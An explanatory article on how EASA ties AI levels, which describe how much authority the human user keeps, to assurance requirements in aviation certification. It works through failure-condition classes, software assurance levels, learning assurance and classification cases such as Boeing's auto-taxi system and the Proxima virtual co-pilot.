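# How EASA's AI Levels Tie Human Authority to Assurance Requirements

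## How aviation decides how much proof a system needs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates civil aviation safety in the European Union. It certifies aircraft and equipment, approves the organisations that design and maintain them, and drafts safety rules. It also works out how to approve systems that contain artificial intelligence, such as a camera system that finds the runway for a pilot or a program that predicts an aircraft's climb for an air traffic controller. EASA gives each such system an AI level, which reflects how much authority the human user keeps, and an assurance level, which reflects how rigorously the developer has to work given the harm a failure could do. Together, the two levels determine which of EASA's numbered objectives the developer has to meet.

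The assurance level is much older than the AI level. It comes from ordinary aircraft certification, where engineers worked out long before machine learning how much evidence a function needs based on how dangerous it is.

### Failure conditions and their targets

EASA sets the general safety requirement for aircraft systems in CS 25.1309, part of its certification specifications for large aeroplanes. Engineers analyse "failure conditions", which are effects on the aeroplane or its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. Early in a design, they work out what would happen if each aircraft function stopped or malfunctioned, and place each failure condition in one of five classes. The class determines a probability target and a development assurance level (DAL), the rigour that EASA expects of the development work.

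| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target, average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | below about 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to work reliably, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | below about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | below about 10⁻⁵ | C |
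| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | about 10⁻³, for reference only | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | none | E |

The letters follow industry practice. EASA asks only that the level match the severity of the failure condition, and refers developers to the industry standard ED-79A for guidelines on assigning it.

EASA's guidance explains how the smallest number in the table was derived. Historically, serious accidents with operational or airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause at most 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour. The rule-makers then assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number EASA calls arbitrary. Dividing the limit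 equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

A fleet of 500 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 45 million flight hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.045 times over the life of that fleet. This is consistent with EASA's description of "extremely improbable" as something that nobody anticipates in the entire life of a type. If a hundred such conditions were all exactly at that limit, the expected total would be 4.5 occurrences.

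Probability is only part of the requirement. A catastrophic failure condition must not result from any single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

When engineers classify a failure condition, they may count the pilots' ability to notice and correct the problem as an alleviating factor, which can lower the severity. EASA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognise the warning and the response does not overload them, engineers assume for the analysis that the response succeeds. How much engineers can rely on the crew therefore affects the severity class, and with it the amount of proof required, even in an aircraft with no AI.

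### Why software has no failure rate

Parts such as pumps and wires wear out, so engineers can use service records to find a failure rate for each part, then combine the rates to estimate how often a dangerous combination of failures will occur. Software has no such rate because it does not wear out. If a program contains a mistake, every copy has it from the day of delivery, and it causes harm whenever the triggering inputs occur.

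EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended, and a development error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves.

The distinction matters most for backup systems. Suppose three identical computers each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of a hardware fault in a given hour. If the faults are independent, the chance of losing all three in that hour is 10⁻¹². A coding mistake that all three share removes this protection, because the same input triggers it in all of them at once. In a consultation that EASA answered in its *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), the commenter Syiad Al-Duri pointed out that a development error can cancel the redundancy of identical systems even though nothing has failed.

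Exhaustive testing is impractical for complex systems. Even a function with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. For complex systems, EASA therefore accepts development assurance instead, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The required level of assurance rises with the severity of the failure condition. Parts that testing and analysis can cover completely, such as a simple valve, do not need the full process. EASA agreed with the engine maker GE Aviation that such parts may already offer confidence equivalent to level A.

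EASA, Airbus and Boeing also disagreed in the same consultation about how the letters relate to the probabilities. EASA had proposed to list the level of confidence in the development process among the safety objectives. Airbus replied that assigning a DAL is not a safety objective, and Boeing warned that readers could infer a relationship between the DAL and the probability of a failure. EASA agreed with Boeing and withdrew the text, but still held that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence such as DAL A. On either side's account, software at DAL A has gone through the most demanding set of checks, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

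### One requirement, from rule to test

The checks for airborne software come from an industry standard, known as ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to comply with the agency's rules. A developer may use another way if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. The standard sets out objectives, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence that shows they have been satisfied. The developer has to satisfy every objective for the software's level.

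Much of that evidence is tracing, as the low-fuel alert illustrates. EASA requires an alert when any tank that should not run dry has only enough usable fuel left to run the engine for 30 minutes in cruise. Suppose the tank feeds one engine that burns 2,400 kg an hour. The system engineers derive a requirement to raise the alert when usable fuel in this tank is at or below 1,200 kg. A programmer implements the requirement as a comparison and labels the code with the requirement's number. A tester, working from the requirement rather than the code, checks that the alert is off at 1,201 kg and on at 1,200 kg and 1,199 kg.

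The records now link the rule, the requirement, the line of code and the test. A reviewer can follow the links downward to check that every requirement has code and a test, and upward to find unwanted functions by checking that every line of code has a requirement.

If the programmer typed "below" where the requirement reads "at or below", the test at exactly 1,200 kg catches the error. A mistake in the requirement is harder to catch. If the engineers forgot that the tank can also feed a second engine of the same kind, every test would still pass, but the crew would get 15 minutes of fuel after the alert instead of 30. Only someone who compared the requirement with the aircraft would notice. Engineers call this comparison "validation" and use "verification" for checking the product against its requirements.

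### Air traffic software

Air traffic management has its own scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), on which 1 is the strictest. It originated in a 2008 European regulation that has since been repealed. The regulation's first annex, *Requirements applying to the software assurance level referred to in Article 4(2)*, required the level to match the most severe effect that a software malfunction could cause, after allowing for defences in the system's architecture and in the controllers' procedures. Components that could not be shown to be independent of one another all took the level of the most critical one. In a 2019 decision, EASA carried this approach into acceptable means of compliance under the regulation that replaced the 2008 one.

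Besides its labels, the scale differs from the aircraft one in how a level is assigned and who chooses it. CEN (2013), the European standards body, prescribes an allocation method from another industry standard, ED-153, and has developers assess and justify the likelihood of the effects as well as their severity. According to EASA's answers to industry questions, a manufacturer builds a product to the level it expects the market to need, and the air navigation service provider then selects equipment whose level meets its own safety objectives. The same display software could need a stricter level at a control centre without a backup than at one with a second, independent display.

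The provider has to show much the same things as are required for aircraft. Under EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2019), it needs documented processes that produce evidence and arguments that the software behaves as intended.

### What changes when a system learns from data

Machine learning replaces part of the programmer's work with a search. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the notation ŷ = f(x, θ), x is the input, such as a camera image; θ stands for the parameters; and ŷ is the output, such as the position of the runway in the image. In supervised learning, the main subject of EASA's current guidance, people first label a set of n examples with the correct answers y. A cost function L measures how far each output lies from its label, and a learning algorithm adjusts θ to make the average cost small:

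minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Unsupervised learning works on data without labels, and in reinforcement learning a program practises in an environment that rewards or penalises its actions.

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. The learning algorithm uses the training data to adjust the model's parameters. The developers use the validation data to compare candidate models and choose settings, such as the model's size or when to stop training. (Aircraft engineers use "validation" to mean something else.) They keep the test data aside until the end, then use it to estimate how well the chosen model performs on examples that weren't used to build it. If neighbouring frames from one landing video are split between the training and test data, the estimate will be too high.

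The result is a trained model, which consists of the function and the parameters that training produced. The parameters of a frozen model no longer change in service. Freezing keeps the model in operation identical to the one the authority examined, and in ordinary implementations the same input keeps giving the same output.

A frozen model is still very hard to trace. Engineers could trace the low-fuel alert because they could break its rule down to a single comparison in code. They can't do this for "find the runway in the image" because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a runway. The code of a neural network, the most common kind of model for images, is a modest amount of multiplication and addition, and it would look much the same if the network had been trained to recognise cats. A reviewer can trace each line to a requirement to perform that arithmetic, and each line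 can pass its test. But the information about runways is in the parameters, possibly millions of them, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement.

The usual measures of thorough testing also lose their meaning. In conventional software, testers check that their tests have exercised every branch of the code. A single image can run nearly all of a neural network's code, so this measure can be close to its maximum before the testers have learned anything about how the network handles snow or low sun. If the training data contained no images of wet runways at dusk, a review of the code will not reveal the gap, because the mistake was in the data collection.

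EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, says that learned behaviour may be hard to describe fully through the step-by-step flow-down of requirements. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, EASA keeps requirements for the system as a whole but changes the method for the layers that learn. For those layers, the evidence covers whether the data are correct and representative, and whether the model performs well on data it has not seen. EASA calls this extension of development assurance "learning assurance". Experience with it is still limited, and some methods for the most demanding objectives do not yet exist. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components stay below DAL A and B, or below SWAL 1 and 2.

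### EASA's documents on AI

EASA set up an internal task force in October 2018 that produced the agency's first plan for AI, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). EASA then published a series of roadmaps, which contain plans, and a series of concept papers, which contain the technical objectives. In 2025 it added a notice of proposed amendment (NPA), usually the first public step towards new rules or specifications.

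| Document | Date | Purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 1.0 | February 2020 | Opportunities, challenges and a first action plan | None; a plan |
| Concept paper, Issue 1 | December 2021 | First objectives for machine learning that assists a human (Level 1) | Non-binding guidance |
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | Extends the plan to other techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge | None; for information |
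| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Refines Level 1 and adds human-AI teaming (Level 2) | Non-binding guidance; the latest final edition |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act | Draft for consultation |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft for consultation |

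EASA's concept papers are non-binding in general, but parts of them can become binding on a particular company's product years before any general rule exists. In Issue 1, EASA told developers that the text was not definitive guidance and that following it did not guarantee approval. But it also reserved the right to refer to the material in individual certification projects, and by 2023 it was applying the concept papers through special conditions. A special condition is a requirement that EASA writes for one project when the existing rules do not cover a novel feature, and the applicant has to meet it.

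EASA is still developing formal rules. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, places the rulemaking in a phase that runs from 2024 to 2027. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned a second notice for 2026. EASA (2026) took comments on Proposed Issue 3 until 12 August 2026.

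The concept papers organise their objectives under four "building blocks", which date from the first roadmap. These are their names and contents in Issue 2:

- **AI trustworthiness analysis:** the developer describes the application, including its AI level, and assesses its safety, information security and ethics.
- **AI assurance:** the developer applies learning assurance, makes the model's behaviour understandable to engineers and investigators, and provides for the recording of data in operation.
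- **Human factors for AI:** the developer gives the end user usable explanations and designs the cooperation between person and system.
- **AI safety risk mitigation:** the developer adds protection against the risk that remains because nobody can fully inspect the model.

EASA requires the full trustworthiness analysis for every application. The depth of the other three depends on how critical the application is and on its AI level.

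## The AI levels and the authority left to the human

A developer who wants EASA to approve an AI system has to assign it an AI level early on. The level depends on what the system does for its end user (the pilot, controller or other person working with it in operation) and on the authority that person keeps.

### From four functions to six levels

EASA took the functions from research on how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They distinguished four functions, which a controller watching two converging aircraft goes through in order:

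- **Acquiring information:** radar and radio supply the positions and heights of both aircraft.
- **Analysing it:** the controller projects both tracks forward and sees that the aircraft will pass too close.
- **Deciding:** the controller chooses between turning one aircraft, climbing the other and waiting.
- **Acting:** the controller transmits the instruction.

A machine can take over any of the four functions to any extent. Radar has automated most of the first function, for example, while the controller still makes every decision. A system in this model therefore has a separate degree of automation for each function and no overall degree.

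EASA built its scale on this model. From HARVIS, a European research project, it took the distinction between "automation support", where a machine helps a person perform a function, and "automatic" performance by the machine itself. It then divided the automatic functions according to what the end user can do about them:

- **Directed:** the end user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
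- **Supervised:** the end user can monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions relatively independently. Both work from a shared picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded:** the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

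To separate the middle levels, EASA added authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. Deciding here means only selecting one course of action from several, which software can do.

| AI level | Function given to the system | Authority of the end user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support for acquiring or analysing information | Full | A camera system that shows the pilot where the runway is |
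| 1B, human assistance | Support for decision-making | Full | A program that suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | Proxima, an imagined virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet with one operator who steps in after an alert |
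| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | A drone that flies its route with nobody assigned to watch it |

The examples come from Issue 2 of the concept paper, except the one for 3B, which is only an illustration.

EASA added authority to its table of AI levels in a later version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) reproduces an earlier version, in which Level 2 was a single level for systems that a human oversees and can override. Level 3A covered systems that a human can override, and Level 3B covered systems that nobody can override. The newer table distinguishes a pilot who directs the system from one who shares decisions with it, a distinction missing from the older table.

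The change also left some systems at the highest levels without a matching definition. One example would be a collision-avoidance function that the pilot on board cannot interrupt, which would have been 3B in the older table. Under the newer definitions it isn't "non-supervised", because an end user is present, or "safeguarded", because that user can't override it. EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level, which would presumably still make it 3B.

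### Level 0

Issue 2 has no level below 1A. In 2026, EASA described a Level 0 for AI that supports automated information acquisition and analysis but has no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3, that draft separates Level 0 from Level 1 only by whether an end user interacts directly with the AI.

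One of EASA's older cases shows what the new level might change. Europe's Network Manager, which balances air traffic against capacity, predicts each flight's path in space and time. In this case, a neural network estimates the climb and descent rates used in these predictions. EASA placed the network at Level 1A because it makes the predictions more precise without suggesting any action.

By a rough estimate in the same document, a normal day of 30,000 flights involves 300 million computed trajectories, or about 3,500 every second. Nobody looks at the network's individual outputs, so the system seems to lack direct contact with an end user. But people and other machines make decisions based on the trajectories several steps later. Whether the system stays at Level 1A or belongs at Level 0 would depend on whether such a remote connection counts as a "link to decision-making".

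### How a developer assigns the level

Objective CL-01 in Issue 2 requires the developer to classify the system and justify the result. EASA supplies several rules for doing so.

The developer grades only the system that contains machine learning, and leaves out tasks that people perform alone or that conventional subsystems perform. Within that system, the developer looks at the high-level tasks, meaning those at the highest level of interaction between the person and the machine. For the auto-taxi system, that means something like "taxi to the gate" rather than "estimate the distance to that truck".

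EASA warns against grading a system's smaller functions separately because this can make the level too high. For instance, a runway-finding system may automatically discard detections that look implausible, and pilots neither review those choices nor are meant to. Someone grading that function alone could call it a non-supervised automatic decision and assign Level 3B, even though the system is only a cockpit display.

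If several levels apply, the system takes the highest one it reaches with its full capability. If the developer is in doubt, the higher level applies. The level does not change in operation. For example, a system that only gives advice in cruise but can take over tasks during the approach keeps the level of its approach functions for the whole flight, even when a fault has disabled those functions.

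A level applies to a particular use of a model. For example, EASA considers a visual landing system from the company Daedalean that uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it provides information without suggesting an action. If a developer connected it to the autopilot, EASA would expect a new classification, probably Level 2 or higher, even if the neural network were unchanged.

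The rule against slicing and the rule for taking the highest level have opposite effects. The more finely the developer describes the tasks, the more likely one of them is to reach a high level. The resulting level therefore depends heavily on how the developer words the list of high-level tasks, which EASA can challenge when it reviews the justification.

### Suggesting a radio frequency

A Level 1A system may sort, combine or predict information, while a Level 1B system helps the end user select a course of action. EASA illustrates 1B with a program that monitors the controller's radio calls, recognises a frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before the radio is tuned. The pilot can only accept or correct the suggestion, but EASA still counts this as support for decision-making.

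Developers can easily misjudge this boundary. HaGen uses a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to draft possible hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports. Its developers' paper, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), places it at 1A on the grounds that a safety analyst reviews, classifies and accepts every output and the model makes no decision. This rules out Level 2 but not 1B, where the human also makes every decision. An analyst who accepts or rejects a drafted scenario is in much the same position as the pilot with the suggested frequency. The better argument for 1A is that a hazard scenario describes what could go wrong and does not recommend what to do about it.

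Kairós Aeroespacial's cockpit system, FOR-DEC AI, is easier to classify. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it helps crews organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty when making decisions. Organising information is a 1A function, but comparing options supports a decision, so the system would be at least 1B under the highest-level rule.

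The radio example also shows an inconsistency in Issue 2. EASA writes in the introduction that the end user implements all actions at Level 1, but adds in the detailed guidance that a Level 1 system may implement actions automatically without this affecting its level. With the radio program, the pilot may tune the radio by hand, or the system may send the frequency to the avionics as soon as the pilot accepts it. EASA classifies the program as 1B in general, but remarks that the two versions need different levels of assessment.

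But EASA also classifies automatic implementation of a course of action as 2A, "even when the decision is taken by the end user". Its example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach. Read literally, the wording also covers a program that tunes the radio after the pilot agrees.

A developer can keep the radio program at 1B by arguing either that the conventional avionics do the tuning and conventional subsystems don't count in the classification, or that a single accepted setting doesn't amount to a "course of action". EASA does not choose between these arguments in its discussion of the case. Until it does, a cautious developer could cite the rule for doubtful cases and classify the automatic version as 2A.

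The note is the more useful of the two statements about Level 1, because human authority depends more on who selected an action than on who carries it out. A pilot who has approved a frequency has made the decision, whether the pilot or the system then tunes the radio.

### A landing the pilot can abandon

EASA illustrates the step from 1B to 2A with the end of an approach. At the decision height, the crew must either continue the landing or go around (climb away and try again). A 1B system could recommend one of these, while a 2A system can make the choice and carry it out, for instance by continuing an automatic landing. The pilot monitors the 2A system and can still decide to go around.

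In the table, this pilot has "full" authority. But EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval, and the system has just made such a decision. EASA also describes Level 2 as a whole, including 2A, as a partial release of authority to the system under the end user's full oversight.

The two descriptions are compatible only if "full authority" means a complete right of veto. If the pilot does nothing, a system that needs approval would have to wait, whereas a system that the pilot can only veto carries on with the landing.

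How useful the veto is depends partly on how much time the pilot has. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 12 feet per second, so from a decision height of 200 feet it reaches the ground in roughly 16 seconds. The pilot has to notice the system's choice, disagree with it and take over within that time. Human-factors research, rather than the word "full" in the table, has to determine whether people can supervise in this way.

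"Full" is accurate in the ordinary sense for the assistant that configures the aircraft on the pilot's decision. Level 2A therefore includes both systems that only carry out human decisions and systems that make decisions subject to a veto. The two kinds divide authority differently, although the table gives them the same entry.

The June 2026 draft seems to keep this ambiguity. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* summarises the draft's Level 2 as a "progressive release of partial authority" in which the human keeps full control and can override the AI at any moment.

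### Boeing's auto-taxi system

Boeing is researching a system that drives an airliner between the runway and the gate. According to EASA, which studied the system with Boeing under an innovation partnership, it receives the controller's taxi clearance by radio, reads it back and plans a route. The crew confirms the route and activates the system, which then operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. A laser sensor detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes around them. The pilot who would normally steer the aircraft monitors the system instead and can take control at any time.

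The use case classifies the system as Level 2A. The system is clearly above Level 1 because it does more than advise. It lacks most of the features of Level 2B, since it performs a predefined task and does not renegotiate the division of tasks with the crew.

The system does not fit 2A in one respect, because it reads the clearance back to ground control without separate approval from the crew. The controller uses this readback to check that the aircraft has received the instruction correctly. According to the use case, the automatic readback transfers some authority from the human to the machine and leaves the crew with partial authority, which is the table's entry for 2B. The use case still classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that a system should have the level it most closely matches, and that one or a few features of a higher level should not raise it.

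This contradicts the general rules in the same document, under which the highest level applies and doubtful cases get the higher level. A "closest match" rule would let a developer give a system a low level because most of its functions have low authority, even if one has high authority. That would weaken the scale where it is supposed to protect, because a single function that nobody has to approve can be the one that matters most.

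A better defence of 2A is that the readback could count as a lower-level step within the task of taxiing, in which case the rule against slicing would keep it from determining the level. The crew listens to the exchange with ground control and can correct it. It also confirms the planned route before the aircraft moves. Both the controller and the crew would therefore have to miss a misheard clearance before it could send the aircraft the wrong way. This argument needs no exception to EASA's general rules.

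The case also shows that 2B combines several features that can occur separately. The table defines it by partial authority, while the text adds shared situational awareness and the ability to reassign tasks in real time. According to its use case, the auto-taxi system involves a degree of partial authority but no real-time reassignment of tasks, so a system like this fits neither level exactly.

### Proxima, the virtual co-pilot

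When EASA wrote Issue 2, it had found no compelling Level 2 example outside research to illustrate its new guidance. A task force of its scientific committee therefore invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large transport aeroplane with a single human pilot.

In EASA's scenario, the aircraft is descending towards Frankfurt from Paris when the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects, so the pilot has to fly by hand until landing. Proxima can take on tasks such as entering navigation data, communicating by radio, extending the landing gear and managing the failure. It monitors both the aircraft and the pilot's workload, converses in natural language, and adjusts its support as the situation changes.

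The clearest difference between 2A and 2B is whether the division of work can change during the flight. At both levels, the designers fix in advance the full set of tasks that the system could receive. At 2A they also fix which of those tasks it has at each stage of the flight, while at 2B the pilot and the system can reassign tasks as they fly. In another of EASA's examples, the system manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and doesn't touch the throttles.

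EASA grades Proxima's automatic configuration of the aircraft as 2A, and its radio communication and failure management as 2B. Under the highest-level rule, Proxima as a whole is therefore 2B. The pilot can still override its decisions but has given up part of the authority over certain tasks.

Proxima is harder to classify if the pilot loses consciousness. EASA lists detecting incapacitation and adapting support to the pilot's state among its capabilities. Level 2, however, requires an end user who can intervene in the system's decisions or actions, and an unconscious pilot can't. If Proxima only alerted the ground and held the aircraft steady, its designers might still defend classifying it as Level 2B. If they built it to choose an airport and land there without help, its highest capability would be that of a Level 3 system. Since the level is fixed, Proxima would then be Level 3 on every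 flight, even when the pilot stays well.

Pilots' representatives are wary of such transfers of control. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association argues that labelling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary. EASA's classification does not contradict this, since a 2B label does not permit flying with one pilot. Under the classification, though, a certifiable system could in principle hold part of the authority that two human pilots now share.

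### One operator and a fleet of drones

At Level 2, the end user can intervene in the system's decisions or actions whenever they see fit. At Level 3A, the user can override the system only where safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

An operator who watches one drone can follow each of its manoeuvres. An operator who watches 30 drones for ten seconds each returns to the same drone every five minutes. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in that time. The operator can't check each decision as the drone makes it and has to rely on an alert to know where to look.

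With one attentive operator per drone, a developer could argue for Level 2, but a plan for one operator to supervise the whole fleet makes it Level 3A, even though the software on board might be identical. The developer therefore can't determine the level without the concept of operations, the document that describes who uses the system and how. An operator who later adds drones to the fleet may invalidate the original classification without changing the software.

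The 3A operator's authority also depends partly on the alert. If the system fails to detect a dangerous situation, it raises no alert, and the operator may never use their right to intervene.

EASA's Issue 2 separates Level 3A from Level 3B only by whether an end user is present in the loop of operations, and leaves the details for later. Proposed Issue 3, which EASA released for comment, describes Level 3 operations in which the end user is either remotely present or not present at all. The discussion of Level 3 covers the draft's proposals for oversight in those conditions.

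### The case against a single scale

Human-factors researchers have argued about scales of this kind for decades. The best-known one, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. The four-function model he developed with Parasuraman and Wickens refined the scale by letting a designer automate one function heavily and leave another to the human.

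In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. It objected that the levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because it performs many functions, some delegated and some under close human control. The mix changes during a mission.

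Other critics object to the idea that automation and human control are opposite ends of a single scale. Modern flight controls make constant small corrections that no pilot could make by hand, and many of them give the pilot more precise control of the aircraft. Such a scale can't represent this because it treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control.

Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it. The pilot in Boeing's auto-taxi system no longer steers but watches for errors in a system that will usually be right. The table lists the same authority for this pilot as for one who reads a runway display, though the two jobs make very different demands.

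EASA anticipates part of this criticism by distinguishing its AI levels from automation levels, which can change during operation, for example between phases of flight or after a failure. A system's AI level reflects its highest capability and does not change during operation. It is meant to give all fields of aviation a common reference for selecting objectives.

Basing evidence requirements on the most authority a system can ever have is a good answer to the Defense Science Board's point about systems that occupy several levels at once. A pilot needs to know what mode the system is in at the moment, but a regulator has to decide before the first flight what evidence to demand, so it makes sense to cover the worst case.

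It answers the other objections less well. Labelling a system by its highest-level function discards the levels of the others, so a system with one 2B function gets the same label as one with ten. The scale also still assumes that objectives should depend on a single measure, how far authority has moved from the human to the machine. EASA recovers some of the lost detail elsewhere by requiring the developer to document each end user's role, the high-level tasks and how they are divided between person and system, including in degraded modes. A reviewer who wants to know what the human does has to read that description rather than rely on the label.

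Under the EU's general assessment list for trustworthy AI, developers state whether a system has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. EASA does not use these categories to describe oversight, and asks developers who do to define them. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the role has to be clear and workable, with training, alerts and a means of override and recovery.

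## Learning assurance from data to installed model

Developers need evidence that a system's trained model works, whatever the system's AI level. EASA therefore extends development assurance with learning assurance. It defines this as the "planned and systematic actions" that show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The AI constituent should then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness.

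Learning assurance requires planned actions, so under objective DA-01 the developer describes the learning process in a plan. A good score after months of unrecorded trial and error does not qualify. The level of confidence has to be adequate rather than complete. Because the errors are those of a learning process, the developer has to look for them in images, labels and training settings as well as in requirements and code. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA explains that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and process that produced it.

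The AI constituent is the bounded group of hardware and software that contains the model, along with the conventional items that prepare its input and process its output. If the conventional software crops the camera image badly before the model receives it, the constituent misses its requirements however good the model is. The definition mentions a level of performance because a model that finds runways will sometimes miss one. The requirement for a runway model therefore has to state how often the model may err and by how much, whereas the low-fuel alert simply has to appear at 1,200 kg.

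### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development as a V that runs down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to the design of its parts, then up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. EASA draws a W for systems that learn, because the developer verifies the model after training and again after converting it for the computer that will run it in service. The conventional parts follow an ordinary V in parallel.

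| Step | Main objectives | Errors it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | A wrong or missing requirement, or an operating condition nobody listed |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Missing, corrupted, mislabelled or shared examples |
| Model choice and training | LM-01 to LM-07 | An unsuitable model, or a result nobody can reproduce |
| Verification of the trained model | LM-08 to LM-15 | Poor results on new data, with noisy input or in adverse conditions |
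| Conversion to the installed model | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Conversion that changes the model's behaviour, and ordinary coding errors |
| Verification of the installed model | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Differences between the development computer and the one in service |
| Data and learning checks | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 | Gaps in the earlier checks |
| Verification of requirements | DA-10 | A constituent that works alone but not in the complete system |

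In a hypothetical example, a company is developing a model that uses camera images to mark the corners of the runway on a cockpit display. The model is meant to work by day and at dusk, on dry and wet runways, but its training data contain no wet runways at dusk.

### Describing the conditions

Under DA-02, the developer captures the requirements for the constituent, including how it should detect inputs outside its design conditions. The developer also describes the operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) applies to the whole system and, in the example, covers approaches to paved runways by day or at dusk, in dry or wet weather, with at least 5 km of visibility. The operational design domain (ODD), which DA-03 covers, refines this description for the AI constituent. It lists parameters and their ranges, such as the distance to the runway, the sun's elevation and the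 surface condition. It also includes parameters that matter only to a camera, such as contrast and blur from vibration.

The ranges can depend on one another. An aircraft 5 km away can be well to one side of the centreline and still approach normally, but at 500 m it can't. The ODD can be narrower than the OD. If the model performs poorly below 8 km of visibility, the developer can exclude those conditions from the ODD, provided the system recognises them and handles them in another way. Occasionally the ODD is wider, because training slightly beyond the required range can improve results near its limit.

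The developer derives data quality requirements from the ODD (DA-04). These address the accuracy, resolution and origin of the data, the labelling rules, protection against corruption, and how completely the data cover the ODD. EASA expects experts in the system and in the model to review the ODD parameters and ranges (DA-07). The developer also tells the engineers who assess safety about requirements that emerge later (DA-08). For example, if the team discovers that the model needs a minimum image brightness, those engineers have to know because the display may be blank below that level.

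### How the gap arises and how the developer finds it

The company films many approaches (DM-01), and people mark the runway corners in each image (DM-02-SL). A cleaning program then deletes images that look like camera faults, including those from a few landings on wet runways at dusk, which are dark and streaked with reflected light. EASA warns that people or tools can introduce errors when they remove presumed outliers. It also warns of labelling mistakes and the use of different cameras in development and operation.

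DM-07 requires the developer to verify the data throughout this work. One method is to divide the ODD into cells and count the images in each. With four bands of sun elevation, two surface states, three bands of visibility and five of distance, the example has 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 cells. The average cell contains 500 images if the company kept 60,000, but the 15 cells for wet runways at dusk contain none.

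The developer then has to find out why. EASA expects each data set to be unambiguously traceable to its source and every operation to be reproducible, and it requires the developer to keep the data and the processing tools under version control (CM-01). A reviewer can therefore rerun the cleaning program and see which images it deletes. The developer can restore them, film more landings or add synthetic images. Rotating or cropping existing images is a common way to enlarge a data set, but it would not help much here, because a dry runway would still be dry in the altered image.

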